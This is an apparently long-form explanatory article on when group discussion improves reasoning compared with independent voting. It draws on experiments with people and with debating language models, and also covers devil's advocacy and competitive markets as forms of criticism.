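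In the first study, 42 students in Paris answered Frederick's three puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem, and explained their answers. They then read a short printed argument from an earlier participant. One argument for 5 cents was that the two prices would have the right difference and total, while one for 10 cents was just that $1.10 minus $1 is 10 cents. Because the arguments were printed, they carried no tone of voice, and none contained phrases such as "it's obvious".

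When students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, they adopted it in 18 of 40 cases, a repair rate of 45 per cent. When students with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one, they kept their answer in all 35 cases, a spoiling rate of zero. If the spoiling rate is zero, a critic can't lower accuracy, however often it objects to right answers. But the researchers made sure that every student with a wrong answer saw a correct argument, and a real partner who also thinks the answer is 10 cents can't provide one.

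The second experiment used a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

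Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer to the puzzle, 39 per cent switched after reading one argument for the right answer, and nearly all of those who switched could then justify it. People who had been more confident in their wrong answer were no less likely to switch. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle changed their minds. In a control experiment, Trouche and colleagues altered the question so that "cannot be determined" became correct and the same argument became invalid. The argument misled only one of 26 people, so people were responding to the logic and not just to persuasive wording.

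The third experiment tested real discussion. Students in Switzerland answered the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of right answers rose from 22 to 63 per cent. All 11 groups with at least one member who had solved it alone adopted the right answer, even though the most confident member in four of them had a wrong answer. In five groups, one person convinced several others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Three more groups solved the puzzle even though no member had solved it alone.

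The perfect record depends partly on Trouche and colleagues' decision to leave out one group. That group had a member with the correct answer but rejected it because someone such as a widow might be neither married nor unmarried.

The students then worked alone on two new puzzles, one with the same logic and one for which "cannot be determined" was correct, so that always answering yes would not work. Thirty-nine per cent got both right, up from the 22 per cent who had solved the original puzzle alone. Among students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 of 55 solved both. So discussion taught many of them the reasoning, but a good number had accepted an answer they couldn't apply to a new case.

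In the fourth experiment, 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten worked on three arithmetic problems. In one, they had to work out how many books are on a shelf if Julie's favourite is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. The answer is 76, not 77, because adding the two numbers counts the favourite twice. On two of the problems, the groups adopted the right answer in 14 of the 15 cases in which a member had it.

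On the third problem they did so in only 8 of 13, and confidence mattered about as much as being right. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He spends €140 and receives €160, so he makes €20. Many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for more than he sold it for feels like losing the first profit. Children who added up the payments correctly could show how they got €20 but may not have been able to explain what was wrong with €10, which Trouche and colleagues suggest is why they persuaded fewer of the others.

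Several earlier studies had found that groups tend to adopt the answer of their more confident members. In a 1997 experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that person's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. In 2013 Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found that confidence influenced groups more than correctness did. When only one member had the right answer but was unsure of it, that person tended not to mention it.

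Trouche and colleagues reply that someone can pick the right option on a multiple-choice test by luck and have no good argument for it. In their own group experiments, they therefore counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it. They also chose problems on which arguments were most likely to prevail, to test whether arguments can ever outweigh confidence, and found that they can. Confidence will probably matter more in an ordinary meeting, where the person who is right may be hesitant or unable to say why.

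### Did reasoning evolve for arguing?

Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber have proposed an explanation for why people reason better together, the argumentative theory of reasoning, which they set out in 2011 and developed in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves, convince others and judge the reasons others give. Many psychologists instead think of it as a way for individuals to correct their intuitions.

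This theory explains why people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments: a speaker needs reasons for only one side and can rely on listeners to object. Listeners need to accept good arguments and reject bad ones, or others will easily mislead them. The theory therefore predicts that people are more demanding of other people's arguments than of their own. Mercier concluded in a 2016 review that the more opinions conflict, the more of the work consists of evaluating arguments, and the better the outcome.

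The most obvious objection is that people can be good at things their abilities did not evolve for. Groups would do better than individuals on the card task even if reasoning had evolved for planning hunts, because more people would be looking for the answer. Supporters of the theory can point to patterns of bias that fit it well, such as the finding that people reject many of their own arguments when they think someone else wrote them. But these patterns describe how people reason now and can't show what reasoning was for in the distant past. The advice to find a partner doesn't depend on whether the theory is right.

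The benefits of discussion are not limited to Westerners, who may be more used to open debate. In *The benefits of argumentation are cross-culturally robust*, Mercier, Deguchi and colleagues (2016) tested whether discussion also helps in Japan, since people in cultures that value harmony might avoid contradicting each other. This was the experiment in which right answers on the card task rose from 20 to 63 per cent. Other researchers have reported benefits from discussion in an indigenous Maya population. Like the Western experiments, these studies used puzzles with demonstrable answers.

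People sometimes reason very well alone, as mathematicians do. Mercier and Sperber can reply that such people anticipate other people's objections. This is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to test, because any success by a solitary thinker could be attributed to arguing with an imagined opponent.

### The prover and the sceptic

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes gives a related account of deduction, reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2021), she describes a proof as an exchange between a prover and a sceptic. The prover tries to show that a conclusion follows from premises the sceptic has granted. The sceptic asks why a step holds, or offers a counterexample, a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. They oppose each other over each step, but both want to find out whether the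 proof works.

In the card task, a prover might claim that the 4 can stay unturned. A sceptic asks what would happen if it had a consonant on the back. The prover answers that the rule doesn't cover consonants, so a consonant couldn't break it. When the prover then leaves the 7 unturned as well, the sceptic suggests that there might be an E behind it. The prover has no answer, so the 7 has to be turned.

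The two roles help explain some of deduction's odd requirements. The conclusion must follow in every possible case because the sceptic needs only one exception to refute the argument. The steps must be small enough for the sceptic to check. Both sides must set aside whether they believe the premises, because the question is only what follows from them.

Dutilh Novaes argues that her account of proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic holds even though mathematicians usually write their proofs alone. In her view, the sceptic has become part of the method, because a mathematician justifies each step in advance in case a reader questions it. Her account therefore doesn't require a second person, but somebody has to look for counterexamples. Two colleagues who both want the conclusion to be true may both act as provers, leaving nobody to look for them.

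### When groups accept bad arguments

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency called belief bias. Massolo and colleagues tested whether groups resist this bias better than individuals. They gave 239 students in Argentina eight short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed logically. About half the students worked alone, and the rest worked in groups of three to five that had to agree.

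One of the arguments had the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion that some writers are not famous women. The argument is invalid, because if every writer were a famous woman who doesn't act, both premises could still be true but the conclusion would be false. It sounds fine because the conclusion is in fact true.

Groups did slightly better overall, with 6.07 right answers out of 8 compared with 5.70 for individuals. But they did worse on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, averaging 0.99 right out of 2 compared with 1.22. The reported statistics overstate the evidence for both differences, because the analysis counted each group member as a separate case even though the members had answered jointly.

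The groups improved only on valid arguments, where accuracy rose from 68 to 81 per cent. On invalid arguments it fell from 74 to 70 per cent. Groups were more willing to accept arguments in general, calling 56 per cent of them valid compared with 47 per cent for individuals. Someone who looked only at the valid arguments would therefore greatly overestimate how much discussion had improved the students' logic.

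Massolo and colleagues suggest that people who believe a conclusion look for a situation in which the premises and the conclusion are all true. Several people looking together are more likely to find one, but finding it doesn't show that the argument is valid. Adding members helps only if some of them look for a situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false.

Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, repeated the test with arguments about abortion. The 111 students answered alone, then in groups, then alone again. Overall accuracy rose from 67 to 77 per cent in groups, then fell to 73 per cent in the final round. But on invalid arguments for conclusions the students opposed, accuracy fell from 77 to 65 per cent in groups and then to 61 per cent. These should have been the easiest arguments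 to reject, and people's tendency to look for support for their beliefs doesn't explain why discussion lowered accuracy on them.

When the arguments were about abortion, the groups tended to follow the majority. Every argument had a provable answer, but when only one member had started with the right one, the group adopted it in just 7 of 17 cases. Massolo and Traversi speculate that the students argued about abortion rather than logic. They could not test this properly, because 92 per cent of the students were on the same side and most groups contained nobody who disagreed.

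### When talk amplifies a shared mistake

Discussion can also make answers worse when most people begin with the same mistake. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) reports two experiments, each with 40 pairs of students. In one, students judged which of two irregular lines was longer. In the other, they judged whether geographical statements, such as "Lima is west of Miami", were true. Most people accept such statements because they picture South America directly below North America. In fact, much of South America lies further east, and Lima is east of Miami.

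Koriat deliberately included questions that most people get right and questions that most get wrong. The table shows the results for geography.

| | Alone | In pairs | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions most people get right | 79% | 89% | 83% |
| Questions most people get wrong | 34% | 21% | 26% |

On the questions most people get wrong, discussion lowered accuracy by 13 points, and some of that loss remained when people answered alone again. When pairs agreed on a wrong answer to one of these questions, their average confidence rose from 80 to 84 per cent. The experiment with lines showed the same pattern. Across all the questions, pairs did about as well as individuals in both experiments, so an overall average would have hidden both the gain and the loss.

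Koriat's explanation is that people with similar experience draw on the same stock of clues. If most of those clues suggest the wrong answer, a partner will probably supply another misleading one. When two people disagreed, the more confident one usually prevailed, and on these questions that person was more likely to be wrong. But the pairs did even worse than if they had always followed the more confident member, so the arguments they exchanged must also have made their answers worse.

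Most people also get the card task wrong, yet discussion helps with it, because someone who knows why the 7 matters can prove it to the others. Without a map, someone who suspects that Lima is east of Miami has no such proof to offer. Koriat points out that neither of his tasks had an answer that people could demonstrate by argument, so his results don't contradict those of Trouche and colleagues. They show what to expect when group members can only share their impressions.

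### Checking whether discussion is likely to help

In 1986, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis described what a group needs before a correct member can convince the others. The list below adds lessons from the later experiments.

1. The answer is demonstrable. Ask how someone with the right answer would prove it to a person who disagrees, and how they would show what is wrong with the most tempting alternative. If a map, a calculation or a measurement would settle the question, use that before discussing it.

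2. Somebody has the right answer, or the members know enough to build it. They all need the concepts that the proof relies on. In a 1993 study by Iris Levin and Sharone Druyan, discussion made schoolchildren worse at a problem that depended on the difference between two kinds of speed, which they had probably never learned about.

3. The members really disagree. Have everyone write down an answer and a reason before anyone speaks. If the answers are all the same, the agreement may come from a shared mistake, and talking is likely to make people surer without making them more accurate. Someone should then look for a case in which the answer fails.

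4. There is time to argue, and the members use it. Ask the quiet and unsure ones for their reasons, since one of them may be the only person who is right. Before accepting a change of mind, ask the person who changed to explain the new answer or apply it to a fresh example. Someone who can't do either may only have given way.

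## Choosing between discussion and independent answers

A group can use its discussion time to produce more independent answers instead, then take the majority answer or, for numerical questions, the average. This is the strongest alternative to criticism because it also draws on several people or models but doesn't depend on anyone recognising a good argument.

### When a majority vote helps

If three independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, their majority answer is right about 65 per cent of the time. All three are right in 21.6 per cent of cases (0.6³), and exactly two are right in 43.2 per cent (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The table shows how often the majority is right with more voters and at other levels of accuracy.

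| Each person's accuracy | Three voters | Five voters | Eleven voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

Adding voters helps when most people are right and hurts when most are wrong. The first row matches the card task in Moshman and Geil's experiment, where a vote would almost never have chosen the right cards, but most groups that discussed the task chose them.

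With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, because the wrong votes may split. Suppose 40 per cent of people choose the right answer and 20 per cent choose each of three wrong ones. Three voters who break ties at random will be right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent if there were only one wrong answer. *Debate or Vote* proves that with enough independent voters the right answer is almost certain to win, provided it is the most common answer.

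Adding voters improves accuracy less when they tend to make the same errors. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for averaging estimates that are neither too high nor too low overall. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the average of N estimates is as accurate as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues found for the verdicts of AI models, five estimates are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones and a hundred to 3.9, and the equivalent never exceeds four however many are averaged. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the estimates share.

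### Averaging the conclusions of small groups

Mercier and Claidière point out in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that voting and averaging rely on varied and independent opinions, and that discussion tends to make opinions less varied and less independent. A group that wants an accurate average might therefore do better not to talk. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested this with 5,180 people at a live event.

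A speaker on stage asked eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and gave people 20 seconds to write down each answer. People then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

The average of four group answers had an error 49 per cent smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. The benefit appeared only when the researchers averaged several groups. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five separate estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the average of ten separate estimates.

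Navajas and colleagues also found that group answers were less biased than the average of the members' first estimates, but that different groups' answers moved further apart. An invented example shows how this could produce the pattern. Suppose people's estimates are 20 too high on average (the shared error), with a standard deviation of 40. Discussion halves the shared error to 10, but the groups' answers have a standard deviation of 30. The typical error of an average is √(shared error² + standard deviation² / number of answers averaged).

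| Number of people | Error when groups of five talk | Error when everyone answers separately |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 23.7 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 21.9 |

Averaging 1,400 separate estimates would still leave an error of 20. But the evidence that discussion reduced this bias was fairly weak (p = 0.03).

Answering a second time does not seem to explain the gain. On the four questions that nobody discussed, the error of the average estimate fell by less than 3 per cent between people's first and second answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because people had an extra minute for the questions they discussed. The groups were also more accurate than simple rules for combining their members' first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. When the experiment was repeated in a laboratory with 100 people, participants said that they had mostly shared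 arguments and reasoned together.

The crowd was large, but it discussed only four questions, so other questions could give a different result. Mixing people from different groups may also be enough, since the average revised estimate of five people from five different groups was more accurate than the average of everyone's first estimates.

### How discussion can weaken a vote

Averaging can improve numerical estimates, but a group answering a true-or-false question has to choose one answer. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had 250 students in Pittsburgh judge statements about politics and general knowledge, half of which were true. The students voted in new groups of five each round, and every member earned a dollar if the majority was right. Some groups could chat by text for up to three minutes before voting, while others voted without any contact.

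Chat raised the share of correct group decisions from 53 to 60 per cent. The researchers then sorted the statements by how many people had leaned towards the right answer before the vote.

| Statements | Individual votes, no chat | Individual votes, chat | Group decisions, no chat | Group decisions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

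On easy statements, individual votes were slightly more accurate after a chat, but group decisions were less accurate. This can happen when discussion leads people to vote alike, because five people who always vote the same way are only as accurate as one of them. After a chat, 65 to 70 per cent of the votes were unanimous, compared with 15 to 20 per cent without one. If five people vote independently and each is right 77 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time, as it was in the groups that didn't chat. If people had voted independently with the 81 per cent accuracy they reached after chatting, the majority would have been right about 95 per cent of the time.

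On hard statements, the loss of independence helped. Individuals had been right 33 per cent of the time, but groups that voted had been right only 22 per cent of the time. Unanimous groups would have scored 33 per cent even if their members had learned nothing from each other, so only about half the gain from 22 to 44 per cent need reflect better judgment.

Burdea and Woon suggest another explanation, that chat spread doubt and pushed decisions towards guesses. This explanation fits the group decisions but not the slight improvement in individual votes on easy statements.

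Results also varied widely between statements within each level of difficulty. After chatting, every group correctly rejected the claim that Rome hosted the first modern Olympics, but every group also rejected a true claim about public support for background checks on gun buyers.

### Discussion among AI models

Researchers can compare voting and discussion more closely with AI models, because the same models can do both. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced multi-model discussion in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They showed several copies of one model each other's answers and reasoning, asked each copy to use these as advice when revising its own answer, and then took a majority vote.

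Du and colleagues reported that models gave better answers after discussion than a single model did alone. But a vote on the models' first answers, before any discussion, can also improve on a single model, so the gain doesn't show that the models learned anything from one another.

*Debate or Vote* separates the two effects on seven question sets, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the researchers compared a vote on those first answers with several forms of discussion. The table shows average accuracy across the seven sets.

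| Model | One copy | Best form of discussion | Vote on the first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did better on average with less computation, although discussion did better on some question sets. Qwen scored 85.7 per cent on common-sense questions after two rounds of discussion, compared with 83.0 per cent with voting, but longer discussions made its answers worse on average. In a smaller test with GPT-4, the two methods mostly scored within a percentage point of each other. All of these models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the comparison is worth repeating with the model one plans to use.

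The results also depended on how the researchers extracted the models' answers. When they used the program from Du's work, Qwen scored 75 per cent on school maths problems with discussion and 67 per cent with voting. Once the models had to state their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94 per cent and discussion 89 per cent. Some of the earlier advantage of discussion may therefore have come from answers that the program failed to read.

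### Why discussion might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* also offers a proof that discussion leaves expected accuracy unchanged. The proof relies on a martingale, a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. A gambler's money is a martingale if every bet is fair, because the gambler may win or lose any bet but on average has the same amount after it as before.

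The proof describes each model's opinion as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. These can be pictured as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per answer. A model answers by drawing a ball, so its chance of being right is the share of balls in the right answer's colour. When a model sees an answer, it adds one ball of that answer's colour to its urn.

1. Let the urn contain S balls, of which a share p has the right colour. It then contains pS right balls.
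2. The model sees N answers. If all the models start with identical urns and see every answer, including their own, each answer is right with probability p. The expected number of right answers is Np.
3. After the round, the urn contains S + N balls, of which pS + Np are expected to be right.
4. The expected share of right balls is (pS + Np)/(S + N), which equals p.

With 10 balls, 6 of them right, and five answers, the model adds an average of 3 right balls and 2 wrong ones. The share of right balls is then 9 out of 15, still 60 per cent. If all five answers are right, the share rises to 73 per cent, and if only one is, it falls to 47 per cent, but these changes cancel out on average.

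A vote on the five first answers would be right 68.3 per cent of the time. After one round of discussion, the models' urns still have the same expected share of right balls, but a vote is right only 67.5 per cent of the time because discussion sometimes pushes all the models towards the same wrong answer.

### What if good arguments count for more?

The proof depends on the assumption that right and wrong answers add the same number of balls to the urn. The urn doesn't represent the arguments behind the answers, so a valid proof sways a model exactly as much as a fluent mistake does. Given that assumption, it isn't surprising that discussion has no effect on average accuracy.

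Suppose instead that a right answer comes with a better argument and so adds two balls, while a wrong one still adds one. If the urn starts with 6 right balls out of 10 and the model is shown three right answers and two wrong ones, the urn ends with 12 right balls out of 18, or 67 per cent. Even a model that starts with only 2 right balls out of 10 and is shown one right answer and four wrong ones moves from 20 to 25 per cent. If wrong arguments were more persuasive, discussion would lower accuracy in the same way.

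The equal-weight assumption can be far from true for people solving puzzles. The students in Trouche and colleagues' experiment, for example, accepted right arguments far more often than wrong ones. The assumption sometimes fails for AI models too. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of models logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The models first assigned roles to all the characters, then discussed the characters one at a time, revising their answers as they went. Finally, they voted on each role, and another model broke ties.

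| Characters in the puzzle | Average model before | Average model after | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 77% | 17% | 69% |
| 6 | 27% | 56% | 6% | 47% |
| 8 | 23% | 45% | 3% | 36% |

The average model's accuracy roughly doubled, when it should barely have changed if the equal-weight assumption held. These puzzles suit discussion because anyone can test a proposed set of roles against what the characters claim. But part of the gain may come from extra work. The models also worked through each puzzle again, character by character, and Wu and colleagues did not give a model working alone the same number of attempts.

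The vote before discussion was less accurate than the average model, probably because weaker models outvoted stronger ones, which made it an especially weak baseline. Wu and colleagues found that the strongest member set a limit on how well a team did. It would therefore be fairer to compare discussion with the strongest model working alone, given the whole team's computing time.

The evidence in *Debate or Vote* doesn't fit a martingale perfectly either. In most tests, average accuracy barely changed from the first round of discussion to the fifth, but on formal logic, Qwen's fell from 49 to 40 per cent. On arithmetic, a single copy was right 81 per cent of the time, while copies in the first round of discussion averaged 54 per cent.

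The researchers also tested discussion while using the answer key to stop any copy of Qwen from giving up a right answer. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for ordinary discussion and 77 per cent for the vote. Nobody has the answer key in practice, but the result suggests that discussion does worse than voting because copies give up right answers.

### When models give in

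*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* shows how these losses depend on the task. The experiment combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into ten different groups of three, some mixed and some with copies of one model. It compared each group's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds.

On common-sense questions, discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten groups by 0.8 to 8 points. On a broad test of academic knowledge, seven groups got worse, including a group of one Llama and two Mistral models that fell from 40 to 28 per cent. On school maths problems, where a model can check another's working, six of the ten groups improved, including a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models that rose from 88.4 to 92.8 per cent.

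Two copies of GPT-4o-mini lost a little accuracy on all three tests when they discussed the questions with one Mistral, even though the stronger models were in the majority. The models often gave up right answers after reading another model's reasoning, which suggests that they tended to agree rather than challenge mistakes.

Wu and colleagues measured this conformity. Models that began a round of discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time. Starting in an incorrect majority, the strongest model switched to the right answer in 34 per cent of cases and the weakest in only 4 per cent. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to a team's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

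### Helping a minority that is right

If repeated answers pull models towards the majority, one remedy is to filter out the repeats. Nguyen and colleagues propose having an extra model read all the answers after each round and pass on those that differ most from each other and from the majority. Each model also sees how confident the others were and which answer won the last vote. In one example, two of three models gave 117 as the answer to a sum and one gave the correct answer, 124. After ordinary discussion the majority still answered 117, but with the filter the models settled on 124.

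Across six sets of questions, four copies of a model using this method beat a plain vote by between 1.1 and 5.9 points on average, depending on the model. The smallest model gained most. These figures overstate the gain, because Nguyen and colleagues reported the better of two rounds, and someone without the answers couldn't know which round that was. The method also used several times as many model runs as the vote. In addition, a filter that favours disagreement can't separate correct dissenting answers from incorrect ones.

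Another remedy keeps the discussion but overrules the majority in some cases. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies discussed 1,754 questions. After two rounds, they were still split two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right in 175 cases, or about a quarter. Always choosing the correct side in these splits would have raised accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 per cent, but always siding with the dissenter would have lowered it by 19 points.

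He and colleagues trained a small statistical program to spot the majorities most likely to be wrong. It used signs such as whether the dissenter had kept the same position throughout and how often the other models had endorsed each side's reasoning. The program overturned 48 majorities, correcting 39 answers and spoiling 9, a gain of 1.7 points. An AI judge that read the discussions changed many more answers, correcting 70 but spoiling 94. The resulting loss of 1.4 points could be due to chance.

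The program did best on school maths problems, where all 11 of its changes were right. On common-sense questions, it corrected three answers and spoiled two. The overall gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers set the program's level of caution separately for each set of questions, using the same answers they scored it on. With a single setting for all the sets, the best gain was 1.1 points. The researchers also compared the program with a vote taken after discussion, so the result doesn't show that discussion followed by the program's changes beats a vote on the first answers.

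### Which to choose

Voting on separate answers works better when people or models usually get that kind of question right and nobody could prove the answer to someone who doubts it. Discussion works better when a wrong answer is tempting and anyone who spots the error can show why it is wrong. If one model is clearly stronger than the others, its answers alone may beat both methods.

Whether to discuss a numerical estimate depends partly on how many people are available. Twenty people can form four groups of five, agree on a figure in each group, and average the four figures. Five people have less reason to meet, because a single group's answer was no better than the average of five separate estimates.

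Often it isn't clear in advance whether most people will be right. The following procedure keeps the benefits of a vote, but a good argument can still change the result.

1. Everyone answers separately and writes down a reason. Record the majority answer, or the average, before anyone talks.

2. Discuss only the questions on which the answers differ. Present each different line of reasoning once, however many people share it, so that repetition doesn't pass for evidence.

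3. Everyone answers again in private. Record this result separately from the first.

4. If the majority has changed, ask for the specific error in the old answer. Keep the old answer if nobody can name one that the others can check.

5. Once the right answers are known, score both sets of results and count how many answers the discussion corrected and spoiled.

Suppose that over 100 questions the first vote was right 70 times and the final answer 74 times, because discussion corrected 9 answers and changed 5 from right to wrong. The rough check described earlier requires a difference of more than about 7.5, so chance could easily explain a gain of 4. The group should keep recording both results before deciding that the discussions are worth the time. It should also check some of the questions on which everyone agreed, because under this procedure the group never discusses a mistake that all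 its members share.

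## Appointing someone to disagree or to double-check

When everyone in a group agrees, nobody has much reason to look for a mistake they all share. A manager can ask one member to argue against the group's choice, or ask a second person to check the work without taking a side. Either way, the criticism no longer depends on someone happening to disagree. But someone told to criticise may do it badly, and the others may take less notice.

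### The devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a proposal regardless of their own opinion of it. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of experiments on the technique. Participants typically read an expert's recommendation about a business problem, and some also read a critique of it. They then made their own forecast or decision. In a variant called dialectical inquiry, a rival plan based on different assumptions replaced the critique.

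Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk credit both techniques with better results than expert advice alone, although Schwenk's earlier meta-analysis found clearer evidence for devil's advocacy.

Unopposed expert advice is a weak comparison for a devil's advocate. To match effort, a study would give the people who saw no critique a neutral second report of the same length. A devil's advocate objects to good plans as well as bad ones, so by the accuracy formula the technique helps most where plans are often wrong.

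Formal opposition can also hurt a group's morale. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both techniques with ordinary consensus discussion. Raters preferred the recommendations of the groups that used formal opposition, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

An appointed objector may be better than none but still a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with devil's advocates in three conditions: the group knew that the advocate actually held the assigned view, knew that the advocate held the opposite view, or didn't know what the advocate thought. The sincere dissenter had a better effect on the number and quality of solutions people produced than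 the advocate did in any condition.

Pretence alone can't explain this, because an advocate who believed the assigned view was still less effective than a dissenter without the role. The role itself seems to weaken the objection. If a colleague who usually supports your forecasts says that this one is too high, the fact that they object is some evidence of a problem, but if you told them to object, only the content of their objection can count as evidence.

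Another reason, Charlan Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't properly argue with somebody who is pretending. An earlier experiment by her group suggested that a devil's advocate can backfire, because people mainly thought of more support for their original view. In Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), she complains that organisations want the benefits of dissent without the conflict and dislike it brings.

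Nemeth's earlier experiment measured what people thought about, and the later one measured the number and quality of their solutions. Neither measured accuracy. More ideas are useful to a team designing a product, but they don't show that a team would catch an error in a calculation.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option before the discussion, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Half the groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers then measured how far each group favoured information that supported its preferred option when choosing what to read.

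Real disagreement prevented this one-sided search better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence partly explains this, since people who feel sure of a choice see little need to look for evidence against it. But a balanced search is only a step towards a good decision, and this experiment didn't measure accuracy either.

In a later experiment, reported in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. One candidate was the best on the full evidence, but no member could see this alone because each had only part of it. Suppose candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has four. If each member knows all four of B's strengths but a different two of A's, all three will prefer B until they share what they know.

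Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed chose that candidate more often, even when nobody's first choice was right, and more often still when one member had favoured the best candidate from the start. A wrong dissenter could help because disagreement kept people talking, which brought out facts that only one member knew. Disagreement would not help a group none of whose members know the facts, like the pairs who were unsure whether Lima is east of Miami. The experiment tested only real disagreement, so it doesn't show what an appointed dissenter would have achieved.

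The evidence on disagreement in working teams is less encouraging. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of such teams and found that those that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.23). Poor results may cause disagreement as well as follow from it, and a larger 2012 meta-analysis by Frank de Wit and colleagues found almost no overall relationship. But members of a permanent team have to keep working together after they disagree, unlike people who meet for an hour in a laboratory.

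It therefore makes sense to look for a real dissenter before appointing a devil's advocate. If members write down their answers before the meeting, anyone who disagrees can argue for their own view without being given that label. If nobody disagrees, an outsider who prefers the rival option may be able to fill the role. If the group still has to appoint an advocate, that person should have to name a particular step or assumption that fails, because someone appointed to object will do so whether or not the reasoning is sound.

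### When the critics are competitors

A colleague who disagrees usually still wants the group to find the right answer, but a competitor may gain by keeping it secret. To test whether competitors still learn from each other, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion of the card task with auctions in which people bid against each other for the cards. People learned as much from the auctions as others did from ordinary group discussion, and they could apply what they learned to new problems.

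Earlier experiments in *The Effect of Monetary Feedback and Information Spillovers on Cognitive Errors* (Budescu and Maciejovsky, 2004) show where such learning comes from. Ninety-six students in Germany first attempted the card task alone and then traded the four cards in markets of eight people. Only the two cards in the right answer paid a dividend. After each of 16 three-minute rounds, traders learned how much they had earned. The share who could solve the task alone rose from 17 per cent before trading to 70 per cent afterwards.

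The dividends gave traders something close to an answer key, which a critic rarely has. Another 128 students traded without learning their dividends after each round, and they made the usual mistake of bidding less for the 7, which belongs in the answer, than for the even number, which doesn't.

The researchers then told some traders the answer but still withheld the dividends. When at least two of the eight knew it, the 7 sold for more than the even number. Most of the other traders learned nothing from this and went on bidding as before, while the informed traders bought the right cards from them and earned more than twice as much in dividends. An outsider could have read the right answer from the prices, although most traders still had it wrong.

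In a simpler auction with four bidders, where everyone could see who was bidding for what, only 5 of the 54 people who had started without the answer could solve the task afterwards. Informed bidders had no reason to explain their bids, and the others couldn't tell from a bid for the 7 why the 7 matters. None of these four experiments included people who received the same dividends while working alone, so trial and error may account for much of the rise to 70 per cent.

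A partner on the same side speeds up the learning. In *Teams Make You Smarter*, Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues (2010) had some people bid alone and others bid in pairs that competed with other pairs. Among people who had failed the card task at first, those with a partner solved 56 per cent of new versions after ten rounds, while those without one solved 28 per cent. After 30 rounds the figures were 52 and 43 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

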